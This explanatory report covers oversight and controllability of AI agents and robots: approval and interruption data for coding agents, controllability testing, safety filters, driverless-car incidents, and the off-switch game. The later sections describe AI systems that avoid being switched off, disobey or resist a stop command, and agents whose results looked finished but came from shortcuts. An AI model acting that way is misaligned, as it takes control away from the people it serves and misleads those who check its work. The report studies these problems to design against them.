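The early steps of this argument fit the evidence on approvals well. The claim about lost skill rests more on research into other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and on older forms of automation. Mitchell and her co-authors wrote a position paper and don't report a study that followed supervisors of agents over time and measured a decline in their skill. They recommend deliberate pauses at important steps, rotation of reviewers, and regular work that maintains people's own skills.

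Passi and Singh put more of the blame on the companies that build and deploy agents. They draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. The team there examines the agents' results and logs afterwards rather than watching them work, and has found results that looked finished but came from shortcuts or misaligned data.

They conclude that effective oversight has four components: knowing what the system can and can't do, observing its actions, controlling its behaviour, and intervening in time. The "fallacy" is to provide only the last, through a pause button or an approval request, and then treat the user as the safety mechanism. A pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. Yue's case shows that the other components can fail separately. She knew far more about AI than most users and could see the emails disappearing,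 but she had no control from her phone.

Passi and Singh want builders to make an agent's work easier to inspect and constrain, and employers to give reviewers time, training and authority. They accept that this creates extra work for users, who pay for an assistant to reduce their work. If the daughter has to check every fare herself, the assistant saves her little effort. Samir Passi co-wrote this report, the position paper and the interview study with developers, so the three are not independent evidence.

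### The case for selective intervention

Anthropic's usage data support a more hopeful reading, in which people learn to supervise differently. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

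Anthropic interprets this as users changing strategy, from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. Some evidence for this comes from the company's own staff, whose interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025 while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent also helps with supervision by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it, although Anthropic concedes that it may not stop at the right moments.

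The Decoder, a technology news site, was less impressed and wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Part of the increase in interruptions may also be the same objections made in another way, because a beginner who refuses a bad command at an approval request doesn't need to interrupt. Across all users, only 32 per cent of interruptions were to correct the agent or supply missing technical information, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct or inform the agent in about 3 per cent of turns.

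The comparison may also reflect differences between people who kept using the assistant and people who stopped. It covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study was published five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have supervised differently from the start. Someone who books two trips a year will never get that much practice.

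An interruption rate alone can't show how well people oversee an assistant, because it leaves out the mistakes that nobody noticed. If two groups of users each supervise 1,000 turns, 40 of which contain a serious mistake, and each group interrupts 90 times, both have an interruption rate of 9 per cent. But a group that interrupts at random will catch about four of the 40 mistakes, while one that watches for signs of trouble might catch 30.

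To tell whether users are becoming more selective about when they step in or relying on agents is leaving them less involved, researchers would need to know where the mistakes were and follow the same people as they gained experience. If users become selective, they should catch at least as large a share of serious mistakes as before, and catch them before the irreversible step. If they become less involved, that share should fall, and more interruptions should come after the damage or because the agent is slow. Testing users without the agent could show whether they had also lost the skill to do the work themselves.

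Anthropic came close to this design in its experiment with the 1,053 testers by planting a known danger. But the published results compare people by how many requests they had seen in a session, not by their experience with agents, and cover only approval requests. The same method could work for agents that act without asking for approval, if experienced and new users agreed in advance to let researchers plant harmless mistakes in their projects.

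## How is controllability tested when the surroundings change?

Engineers test controllability by checking whether an authorised person or system can see what a machine is doing and change it in time, first under known conditions and then where the machine will work. Planting a known danger, as Anthropic did with its paid testers, shows whether people notice a problem, but not whether the machine will then respond or where it will end up. A delivery robot that halts on command in an empty laboratory may also do so in front of a hospital lift, blocking porters who are trying to get a patient's bed out.

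### States and control points

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024), published by two international standards bodies, provides a vocabulary for such tests. It requires a controllable system to represent its state to a controller, and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions so that its state changes. The controller may be an authorised person or another external agent, such as the software that manages a fleet of robots.

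A state is a stage of operation, for example "loading", "driving" or "waiting for the lift". ISO/IEC recommends that each state last long enough to test, that qualified people be able to observe it, and that defined operations lead into it. A controller can observe the state by querying the robot, receiving a signal from it or watching what it does. Most hospital staff can only watch. In a study described by Tampere University, staff were sometimes unsure where a robot was about to turn and wanted clearer signals. The robot's engineers could presumably have looked up its next turn, but that would not have helped the staff near it.

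A control point is a part of the system where someone can apply a control, such as a switch, a software function or a radio receiver. A span of control is the set of control points that serve a particular purpose. A nurse's span might include the stop button and the drawer, while a remote operator's might include the route and the speed.

A controller engages control by taking over a set of control points and disengages by releasing them. Together these steps make up a transfer of control, which doesn't itself make the robot act. During the transfer, the robot may be unable to detect whether the new operator is paying attention, and the operator may not know whether the robot has received a command. Engagement can include a confirmation, and a moving robot needs one because otherwise the old controller may release control before the new one has taken over.

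The specification also separates safety from success. A robot that refuses a delivery because it misread a label has failed at its job but is in a safe state. If it parks in front of a fire door because that spot is marked on its map, it is working as specified but is unsafe. The worst case is an "out of control state", in which the system can't receive or execute instructions, for instance because it has lost its connection. ISO/IEC also counts uncertain states as unsafe. This rule is strict for robots that use deep learning because, according to the same document, nobody can list all their states in advance.

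The cost of control covers the time, energy and other resources a control uses, and its effects on the surroundings. Even a successful stop has a cost if it delays an urgent blood sample the robot is carrying or leaves the robot blocking the way for a bed.

### A test list for a delivery robot

At Tartu University Hospital in Estonia, a robot carried blood samples from intensive care to the laboratory, through two doors and a narrow, busy hallway. Valner, Masnavi and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments*, describe the trial. For a robot on a route like that, the vocabulary translates into a list of practical tests:

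| Question | Test | A result that should count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop it? | Ask a nurse, a porter, a visitor and a remote operator to stop it without showing them how | Only trained staff find the button |
| From where? | Try from every side, from a wheelchair, inside a lift and where the signal is weak | The remote stop does not work in the lift |
| How fast? | Measure how far it travels after a hazard appears, empty and loaded, on dry and wet floors | It needs more room than the corridor offers |
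| What state is it left in? | Stop it in a doorway and ask one nurse to move it aside | The wheels lock and nobody nearby can release them |
| Who has control now? | Ask the nurse and the remote operator separately | Each thinks the other has it |
| Who can restart it? | Press the stop button, then send "go" from the control room | The robot moves off with the nurse in front of it |
| What did the stop cost? | Time the delay until the delivery resumes | The sample misses its deadline |

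The last test can fail often. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, simulated two delivery robots using 33,079 recorded transport requests from a German university hospital. They assumed that repair times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 12 minutes, and that a specimen has to arrive within 25 minutes. On those assumptions, the repair alone takes longer than 25 minutes in about one fault in eight (e^(−25/12) ≈ 0.12).

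### How far a robot travels before it stops

For the third test, distance is more useful than time, because the question is whether the robot reaches the person. A robot moving at speed *v* that starts to brake after a delay τ, and then slows at a rate *a*, travels

d = vτ + v²/(2a)

Suppose someone steps in front of a robot that is moving at 1 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². A remote operator sees this 0.25 seconds later and takes 1 second to react, and the stop command needs another 0.25 seconds to reach the robot. The total delay is 1.5 seconds, so

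d = 1 × 1.5 + 1²/(2 × 1) = 2.0 m

If a sensor on the robot triggers the brakes after 0.1 seconds, the robot travels 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 m before stopping. Braking takes 0.5 m in both cases, so the difference comes from the delay. At 2 m/s, the remote stop takes 5.0 m and the onboard stop takes 2.2 m.

These figures assume favourable conditions. A quarter of a second is the typical delay that Waymo reports for its agents abroad, and other companies report longer delays. The figures also assume that the operator is already looking at the right screen. In the earlier example of 21 hospital robots sharing one operator, a request waited 95 seconds on average, and a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 95 metres in that time.

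A nurse standing beside the robot with her hand already on the stop button still needs about a second to react, so the robot travels 1.6 m. Neither she nor the operator can stop it in time to protect someone who steps out one metre ahead.

The robot's onboard systems therefore have to detect obstacles, brake, limit its speed near people and respond to a lost connection. The robot also needs a physical stop button that works without a network, because a bystander may see a danger that the sensors miss. Remote staff can still make decisions that can wait seconds or minutes, such as choosing another route, answering a question, allowing a restart or taking the whole fleet out of service.

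### Safe sets and safety filters

A robot can reach a state in which it can no longer avoid a collision. For example, if it is moving at 1 m/s and a person is standing 0.3 m ahead, it may hit them even if it brakes at once. Control theorists therefore look for the safe set, the states from which the robot can still avoid failure whatever the people around it do within stated limits.

Let *x* be the state of the robot and the people near it, including positions and speeds. Let ℓ(x) be the safety margin, here the gap in metres between the robot and the nearest person, counted as negative if they overlap. The value function is

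V(x) = max_π min_d min_t ℓ(x_t)

where π is the rule by which the robot chooses its commands, *d* is any pattern of human movement that the designers allow for, *t* runs over all future times, and x_t is the state at time *t*. In words, V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the robot responds as well as possible and people move in the most awkward way allowed. The safe set consists of all states where V(x) is above zero.

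A computer can find V by working in small time steps:

V(x) = min{ℓ(x), max_u min_d V(x′)}

Here *u* is the robot's next command, *d* is now the people's movement during that one step, and x′ is the resulting state. The program starts with V equal to ℓ everywhere and applies the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing.

A safety filter uses the result to check every command on its way to the motors:

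1. A planner, an AI model or a remote operator proposes a command.
2. The filter works out which states could follow, given the movements that people might make.
3. If all of them lie in the safe set, the command goes through unchanged.
4. Otherwise the filter replaces it with the closest command that keeps the robot in the set, such as a lower speed or full braking.

The filter works without information about the reason for a command, so it can handle commands from a language model whose reasoning nobody can verify or from a tired operator with a joystick.

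Assumptions about people enter through *d*. Take the robot that moves at 1 m/s and needs 0.6 m to stop, with a person 1 m ahead. If the designers assume that people stand still, V is 0.4 m and the robot may carry on for the moment. Now suppose they allow for someone walking towards the robot at 1.2 m/s, the walking speed in Siwek and Świetlicka's simulation. The robot takes 1.1 seconds to stop, and the person covers 1.32 m in that time, so V is 1 − 0.6 − 1.32 = −0.92 m. The robot has left the safe set. A filter built on this assumption would have slowed it to about 0.55 m/s by then. (This counts only contact while the robot is moving, since nothing can stop a person from walking into a parked one.)

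If the designers also allow for someone running at 3 m/s, the robot needs a gap of 3.9 m. It will seldom have that much room during visiting hours, so it will creep along or stand still, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. A narrower assumption keeps the robot moving, but the guarantee no longer covers a running child.

The floor also affects stopping distance. If a freshly mopped corridor halves the braking rate, the onboard stopping distance rises from 0.6 to 1.1 m, and a filter set for a dry floor will let through commands that lead to a collision.

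Exact calculation soon becomes impractical as variables are added. With four variables and 50 values for each, the program must check 6.25 million states. A second person adds two position variables, which raises the total to more than 15 billion. Engineers therefore often use a smaller set of states that is easier to check, such as those from which one prepared manoeuvre, like braking in a straight line, is sure to work.

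The choice of ℓ is just as important and easier to overlook. If the margin measures only the distance to people, a stationary robot always counts as safe, even when it blocks the doorway of an operating theatre. For the filter to prevent this, the designers have to count blocking a passage as a failure. The robot would then have to decide before entering a passage whether it might be unable to leave, and stay out if so.

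### Noticing that the conditions have changed

A filter's guarantee holds only while its assumptions are true. The operational design domain lists such assumptions. For the delivery robot, it might specify dry floors, corridors at least two metres wide, working lifts and a phone signal. A runtime monitor is software that checks during operation whether the robot is still within that domain and working properly. It might compare the wheels' rotation with the robot's actual movement to detect a slippery floor, or compare a laser scan with the map to detect a row of parked beds.

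Each monitor needs a threshold and a response. A weak signal may be a reason not to start a trip, whereas a slipping wheel means the robot should slow down immediately. If the robot can't continue, it should reach a minimal risk condition, which the car industry usually defines as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

Some conditions are easy to specify but hard to detect, and a car that fails to detect a road closure won't slow down, ask for help or stop in response to it. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, where nobody was hurt, and that another incident involved highway patrol vehicles. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from freeways on 11 November because its cars kept entering construction zones despite corrective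 measures. If such closures were outside the cars' domain, the monitors failed to detect them; if they were inside it, the cars handled them badly.

In that case people had to change the domain from outside. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway rides in the state. The department's order covers only California, but Waymo also withdrew from freeways in its other markets.

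### When stopping blocks the street

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in the Presidio, a large park beside the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, while the bridge was closed and crowds were leaving the fireworks. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a letter in which Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that the cars "became immobilized in travel lanes" and brought traffic to a standstill. Waymo blamed extreme congestion. Each car may have been right to stop, considering only its own risk of a collision, but a line of stopped cars blocked the road.

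ABC7 San Francisco reports that many people in the area lost mobile phone service that evening. Koopman, the safety engineer, told the station that a car without communications can't get help, and that a few dozen remote assistants can't free 100 cars at once. It is not clear from the public accounts whether the cars lost their connections. A test should combine lost communications with more stuck cars than the assistants can handle, because a crowd can jam the streets and overload the phone network at the same time.

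Several cars then ran out of battery and crews had to tow them away, according to Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*. As its battery drains, a car that remote staff can guide may become one that nobody can move without a truck. The same can happen indoors. The robots in Siwek and Świetlicka's simulation have a 4 kWh battery, use 0.025 kWh per active minute, and go to recharge when the battery falls below 25 per cent. At that point they have 40 active minutes left, so a test should include a long wait on a low battery.

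The floods of 18 November are a harder case, because stopping for deep water is sensible. Barmann recounts that earlier in the year a glitch had sent Waymos into deeply flooded streets in San Antonio. In San Francisco, several cars stopped instead. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026), which collects local reports, describes one that halted on Oak Street in front of water spouting from a manhole. Stopping kept the car out of the flood but blocked one of the few passable lanes, so other drivers had to go through deeper water to get round it.

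Another passenger spent an hour and a half in a car that pulled over about ten times as it met flooded streets. The ride was miserable for her or him but better for the rest of the traffic. A third car stopped at a junction on Fell Street. Its passenger called the company, which transferred her to three specialists in turn, and they needed half an hour to move the car to the right-hand lane. In the terms of TS 8200, a controller had engaged, but the car was slow to reach the state that the controller wanted.

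Waymo paused the service at around 11 that morning. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) notes that the company said it had tracked the storm in advance and had already reduced its fleet, though by then cars were already stuck. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that for the next storm the company acted earlier, stopping all rides from 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, before the worst of the forecast weather and the year's highest tides.

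Pausing service early applies the idea of the safe set to a whole fleet. A car boxed in on a flooded street may have no good action left, so a pause is most useful before the car sets out. Similarly, a car should enter a junction only if it can see room to leave on the far side. After the blackout of December 2025, Waymo reduced the number of requests its cars send, but a car that sends fewer requests may still have nowhere to pull over.

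A stopped car can also be dangerous for the person inside it. Barmann retells a passenger's account of sitting in an immobilised car one night in May while two vandals smashed its windscreen. For about ten minutes he could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car. He was closer to the danger than anyone at Waymo, but he had no control point that would have helped.

### Robots in hospital corridors

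Valner and colleagues in Tartu ran into a small version of the same problem. When the hallway filled up, the robot's best option was to wait somewhere safe until it cleared. This requires a way to detect congestion and report it to the fleet software, but the open-source system they used did not support such behaviour. They advise keeping robots close to the walls and away from lifts as far as possible. For the delivery robot, then, a minimal risk condition means waiting in a particular alcove on the map, and the robot needs enough battery and a clear enough path to get there.

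Staff must also be able to stop the robot and move it out of the way, which becomes harder as robots gain arms, sensors and weight. Moxi, a delivery robot at a hospital near Seattle, weighs 300 pounds (136 kg). An intensive care nurse there told Proof News that it often got lost, asked for help with lift buttons and moved back and forth in front of the lift doors. This is only one nurse's account, but it shows why tests should consider where a robot stops, since a stall that would only delay a delivery in a store room holds up patients at a lift.

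Control in Tartu depended on things outside the robot. It communicated over a mobile phone network, and the team found it crucial to look for places without a signal. A robot that stops wherever it loses contact can't be restarted remotely, so it may do better to continue slowly to the next point with a signal. The doors had no central control, so the researchers built devices that swiped a key card or triggered a sensor. These devices ran out of power, and the team said they created a security risk. The robot delivered its samples, which shows that the task is feasible, but the paper doesn't report a success rate over many trips.

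Hospitals treat patients in the corridors when the emergency rooms are full, so a robot may find the same corridor free one day and cluttered the next. *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024) simulates the same encounters between a robot and a person in both conditions. It reports that in a wide, free corridor the robot usually avoided a collision, but that it needed to get better at foreseeing conflicts.

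The people who meet a robot most often may not be the ones it serves. In *How Socio-Technical Factors Can Undermine Expectations of Human-Robot Cooperation in Hospitals*, Tornbjerg and Kanstrup studied a Danish hospital basement that porters and kitchen staff shared with mobile robots. A test in which only nurses press the stop button would leave out workers like these.

### What the usual measures miss

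Developers often count interventions, the occasions on which a person has to step in. As with software assistants, a low count may only mean that nobody noticed the mistakes. The count also depends on what is treated as an intervention. Every delivery in Siwek and Świetlicka's study needs someone to load the robot and someone to receive the item, and many need someone to clean the robot afterwards, but a fault log would not record this work. Under the dispatch rule that took staff workload into account, 46 per cent of robot trips began when no transporter, the worker who moves items around the hospital, was free. During a trial, an engineer usually stands nearby, which hides the lack of free staff.

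Takeover time runs from a request for help until a person has control. It doesn't measure how long the robot took to notice the trouble, whether the person understood the situation, or how long the robot then needed to reach an acceptable state. The last of these was the one that mattered on Fell Street. An average can also hide the few cases that do the most harm. If 99 takeovers take 5 seconds each and one takes 30 minutes, the average is only 23 seconds.

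The rate of successful stops has a similar limitation, since the car on Oak Street scored perfectly on it. The rate should be reported with the distance travelled, where the machine stopped, how long it could stay there and who could move it.

Small trials are also weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. If a robot stops correctly in all of 100 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 trials without a failure. Even then, the result applies only to conditions like those in the trials, as with conformal prediction.

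### From one place to the next

Suppose a delivery robot needs a person to intervene on 2 of every 100 trips at night and 10 of every 100 during the day. If the maker runs four fifths of its trials at night, it will correctly report 3.6 interventions per 100 trips. A hospital that uses the same robot but makes four fifths of its deliveries by day will average 8.4.

The people who can help a robot also change. The simulated hospital has 30 transporters during the day and only 8 at night, so although a robot meets fewer obstacles then, it also has fewer people to rescue it. Siwek and Świetlicka cite a field study by Mutlu and Forlizzi in which staff welcomed a robot in one hospital unit and resented the same robot in another, depending on their workload and how often it interrupted them. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) gives building layout, choice of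 tasks and handover procedures as further reasons why results don't carry over to other settings.

After 4 July, Waymo pointed out that its cars had successfully served World Cup matches, the Super Bowl and the NBA All-Star Weekend. That is evidence of how the cars handle large crowds, but it doesn't show how they will cope when a major bridge is closed and the phone network is failing. Lurie wanted the company to "prove it before you deploy it". Nobody can stage every combination of crowd, weather and power cut, but a company can show beforehand that its cars find a harmless place to wait when the connection fails in heavy traffic, and that its staff can clear a given number of stranded cars within a given time.

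Valner and colleagues recommend testing in simulation first, then in a similar building and finally where the system will be used. Short trials at the last stage still miss slow changes. For long deployments, *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends logging missed dockings, dropped connections and recovery times, starting on the first day. TS 8200 also provides for retrospective validation. For a hospital, this could mean repeating the stop tests after a software update, a move to another ward or a change in the night shift, and adding each new kind of failure to the list.

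## Should a robot always obey, and whom?

A robot should almost always stop when someone tells it to, but it should sometimes refuse an order to act. Building both rules into one machine is hard because a robot that can recognise a mistaken order may also conclude that a command to stop is mistaken. Tests in a hospital corridor show whether a robot is able to stop, but how its designers defined its goal determines whether it has a reason to stop when its own estimates favour carrying on.

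### The off-switch game

Many AI systems choose the action that scores best on a fixed objective, and being switched off usually scores badly. As the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed that a robot should aim at whatever the person wants but be unsure what that is, to give it a reason to leave its off switch alone.

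The game has one person and one robot, which is considering an action such as throwing out an old box of tablets. The action is worth *U* to the person. She knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The robot moves first and has three choices:

1. It acts at once, which is worth *U*.
2. It switches itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It proposes the action and waits. The person then either lets it go ahead, which is worth *U*, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

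Suppose the robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that throwing out the box is worth +10, because the tablets are out of date, and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10, because the woman still needs them. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the woman never makes a mistake, she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

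Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for the decision of a person who never errs is at least as good as acting at once or switching itself off would be for the robot. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, because the robot learns from the person's decision. If she switches it off, the action would have been bad for her.

Real people do make mistakes. If the woman makes the wrong decision with probability *p*, whichever decision is right, waiting is worth

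0.6 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × 10 × p = 6 − 10p

This is more than 2 only if *p* is below 0.4, which is the robot's probability of being wrong. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot does better by waiting only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 95 per cent sure should wait only for someone who is wrong less than one time in 20. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting, and loses if the person makes a mistake.

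The original paper assumes that people err more often when less is at stake. The person lets the action go ahead with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is what the action is worth to her and β measures how erratic she is. If β is 5, she wrongly stops an action worth +10 about 12 per cent of the time, and one worth +2 about 40 per cent of the time.

Some people err so often that it makes little sense for a robot to defer to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They add that this argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

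A robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants will defer more, but it will also be less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible.

Later papers relaxed the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief the robot has and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon modelled people with limited rationality and again found that an AI system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

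*The Oversight Game* (2025) describes an agent that repeatedly chooses between acting and asking. It asks because of rewards it has learned, without any built-in uncertainty about human wishes. Uncertainty may therefore not be the only way to make an agent defer, but such an agent will defer only as reliably as its training taught it to.

### Robots with a wrong model of people

The off-switch game takes the robot's uncertainty as given, but a real robot would have to learn what people want, partly from their orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two robots that receive a series of orders from someone who knows her own preferences but sometimes gives a bad order. One robot always obeys. The other treats each order as evidence of her preferences and does what it estimates she would most prefer.

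They proved that the second robot, if its model of the person is correct and it learns in the best possible way, never does worse on average than the obedient one. It does better unless the person's orders are always right, but to do so it has to disobey sometimes. The worse the person's orders are, the more the robot can eventually gain, but it also learns more slowly, because bad orders are poor evidence of what she wants.

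The result depends on the model including everything the person cares about. Suppose the robot assumes that the woman cares only about fast deliveries and a full battery. She tells it to go the long way round through the hall, because her grandchild is asleep beside the short route. The long way is slower and uses more power, so the robot can find no preferences that would make the order sensible. It concludes that she has made a mistake, takes the short route and wakes the child.

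In simulations, robots whose models left out relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still ended up doing better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

They also found a way for a robot to notice that its model is missing something. One standard learning method picks the preferences that make the observed orders most probable. If its model is adequate, a robot using this method will nearly always agree with the first order it receives. The robot can therefore obey its first ten orders and check whether it would have agreed with each one if it had seen no others. If it would often have disagreed, its model is probably incomplete, and it should keep obeying.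 In the simulations, this check helped robots with missing features and did not harm the others.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but designers should make them err on the side of obedience for now. Their evidence comes only from proofs and from simulated people whose mistakes followed a simple formula. It is also unclear how to apply the advice about features to a robot run by a language model, which has no explicit list of what its user cares about.

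### Making the stop command unconditional

A robot that stops when told to only because it has calculated that deferring is worthwhile may fail to stop if the calculation is wrong. Suppose it puts the chance that an action is good at 90 per cent, and it allows for the woman making the wrong decision 15 per cent of the time. It calculates that acting is worth 8 and waiting is worth 7.5, so it acts.

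But suppose the robot is overconfident, and such actions are good only 60 per cent of the time. Then acting is actually worth 2 and waiting is worth 4.5. A fixed rule that made the robot wait would have lost 0.5 if the robot's estimate had been right, but it gains 2.5 when the estimate is this far off.

One response to the problem of wrong models is therefore to make the stop command work regardless of what the robot estimates. A button that cuts power to the wheels does this mechanically, but it is harder to do in software that plans and learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two earlier attempts. In one, from 2015, Soares and colleagues showed how to adjust an agent's objective so that it is indifferent to being switched off. Such an agent has no reason to resist, but it also has no reason to keep its switch working.

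A robot that people often stop in the hallway might learn to avoid the hallway. In 2016 Orseau and Armstrong showed that, if people don't interrupt too often, certain learning methods still learn the behaviour that would have been best without interruptions.

The toddler in the car is also an objection to an unconditional stop. Whether the objection holds depends on what the car does when the child presses the button. If it pulls over and parks, the child will probably just be late for preschool. If it brakes to a halt in the fast lane, the child could die. The off-switch game leaves out this difference because it gives switching off a value of zero in every case. A stop command that must always be obeyed is therefore only as safe as the way the machine stops.

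### Intelligent disobedience

Trainers teach guide dogs to refuse the command "forward" when a car is coming, and call this intelligent disobedience. The blind handler decides where to go, but the dog can see the car. In 2021 Reuth Mirsky and Peter Stone proposed a robotic guide dog as a challenge for researchers. Such a robot would also need to know when to refuse. Mirsky has since argued that AI systems that work in teams with people should be capable of intelligent disobedience.

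*ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) considers a robot in a care home for elderly people. The robot should respect residents' autonomy and keep everyone safe, and if it refuses a request, it should suggest an alternative if it can. The hard case is a resident with a mental condition who asks for a knife in the dining room. Bringing the knife might get someone hurt, but refusing could humiliate a resident who only wants to cut up dinner. The robot might offer to have the food cut up in the kitchen, which would avoid the danger, but the resident might still feel humiliated.

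The guide dog's refusal is easy to accept because the dog and the handler want the same thing, and the dog has noticed something the handler missed. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) retells an old story about a household robot that agrees to fetch a beer and then decides to do something else. The robot puts its own plans before its owner's, though it has noticed no danger. Slavkovik and colleagues accept that a machine may need to refuse an order, but they argue that human operators should sometimes reject the refusal because machines are sometimes wrong.

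A robot that refuses should therefore give its reason, so that the person can check it. If it says "You took one at ten o'clock", the woman may remember a dose she had forgotten. She may also realize that the robot is wrong, for instance because she dropped that tablet down the sink.

### Refusing an order and resisting a stop

In the off-switch game, refusing an order is like the robot switching itself off, which is worth 0. Carrying on after a command to stop is like acting at once, which could be worth −10. A robot that refuses usually leaves people free to do the job themselves or ask someone else, while one that resists a stop takes a decision away from them. The medicine robot shows how the distinction would work in practice:

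| Situation | Acceptable response | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| The woman asks for another tablet two hours after the last | Refuses, explains why and offers to call the pharmacist | Blocks her way to the cupboard |
| She says "stop" while it is bringing the right tablets | Stops, and tells her that a dose is due | Finishes the delivery because the dose is important |
| She takes hold of a box that it believes is the wrong one | Warns her and lets go | Keeps its grip |
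| She tells it to stop reminding her | Stops, and informs her carer if she has agreed to that | Keeps reminding her |

The third case is the most debatable, because a human carer might well hold on to the box. But a carer could ask the old woman a few questions and judge whether she was confused. The robot may have misread the label, and it can injure her if it pulls against her hand. Its makers can avoid most such struggles by having it check the label before it carries the box away from the cupboard.

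If a robot refuses to fetch something for someone who can't get out of bed, she has no other way of getting it until her carer arrives. Refusing to bring an inhaler during an asthma attack could kill her, so doing nothing is not always the safe choice. A robot that may refuse such orders therefore needs a quick way to reach a person who can overrule it.

A command to stop can also be ambiguous. If the robot is holding the woman's arm as she gets up from her chair and she says "stop", it should hold still and keep supporting her. If it took the command literally and cut power to its arm, she would fall.

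### When people give conflicting orders

The woman and her daughter may want different things from the robot, and a grandchild, a neighbour or a police officer may give it orders too. Designers could rank these people and have the robot obey whoever stands highest. But the right person to obey depends on the order. The grandchild should be able to stop the robot but not to send it for tablets. A better scheme gives each person authority over particular kinds of command, for example:

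| Person | Stop the robot | Send it on an errand | Change the dose limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman, who is the patient | Yes | Yes | No |
| The daughter, who owns the robot | Yes | Yes, unless her mother objects | No |
| The doctor or pharmacist | Yes | No | Yes |
| The grandchild | Yes | Only for harmless things, such as a toy | No |
| A neighbour | Yes | No | No |
| A paramedic or police officer | Yes | Only to move it out of the way | No |

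Under this scheme, the robot refuses to give an extra tablet even if the daughter approves it by phone, because neither she nor her mother can change the limit. The robot can connect them to the pharmacist, who can change it.

If a daughter tells the robot she bought for her mother to give the evening tablets, and her mother refuses them, her mother's decision stands. Paying for the robot doesn't entitle the daughter to decide what her mother swallows. If dementia makes it doubtful whether the mother can still decide, that is a question for doctors and, if necessary, a court, who can give someone else the authority. The robot should not settle it by estimating how confused she sounds.

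Milli and colleagues give a similar pair of examples for cars. A self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow, but it should not let a child switch to manual driving by accident. The command is the same in both cases, so the car has to consider who gave it.

Letting everyone stop a robot works better in a flat than on the street. Most people in someone's flat are there by invitation, and a grandchild who keeps stopping the robot for fun is only a nuisance. On the street, anyone who can stop a driverless car can also trap its passenger, as happened to a man who sat in an immobilised Waymo while vandals smashed its windscreen. Driverless cars therefore need a way to tell a police officer from a stranger, which has proved difficult.

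### A police officer at a junction

On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls with the road safety regulator NHTSA. One concerns junctions where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand, and the other concerns closed freeway lanes. Each seems to cover the company's entire fleet of 4,488 driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

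The junction recall followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The car had probably stopped as ordered and then set off again when it could no longer detect the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

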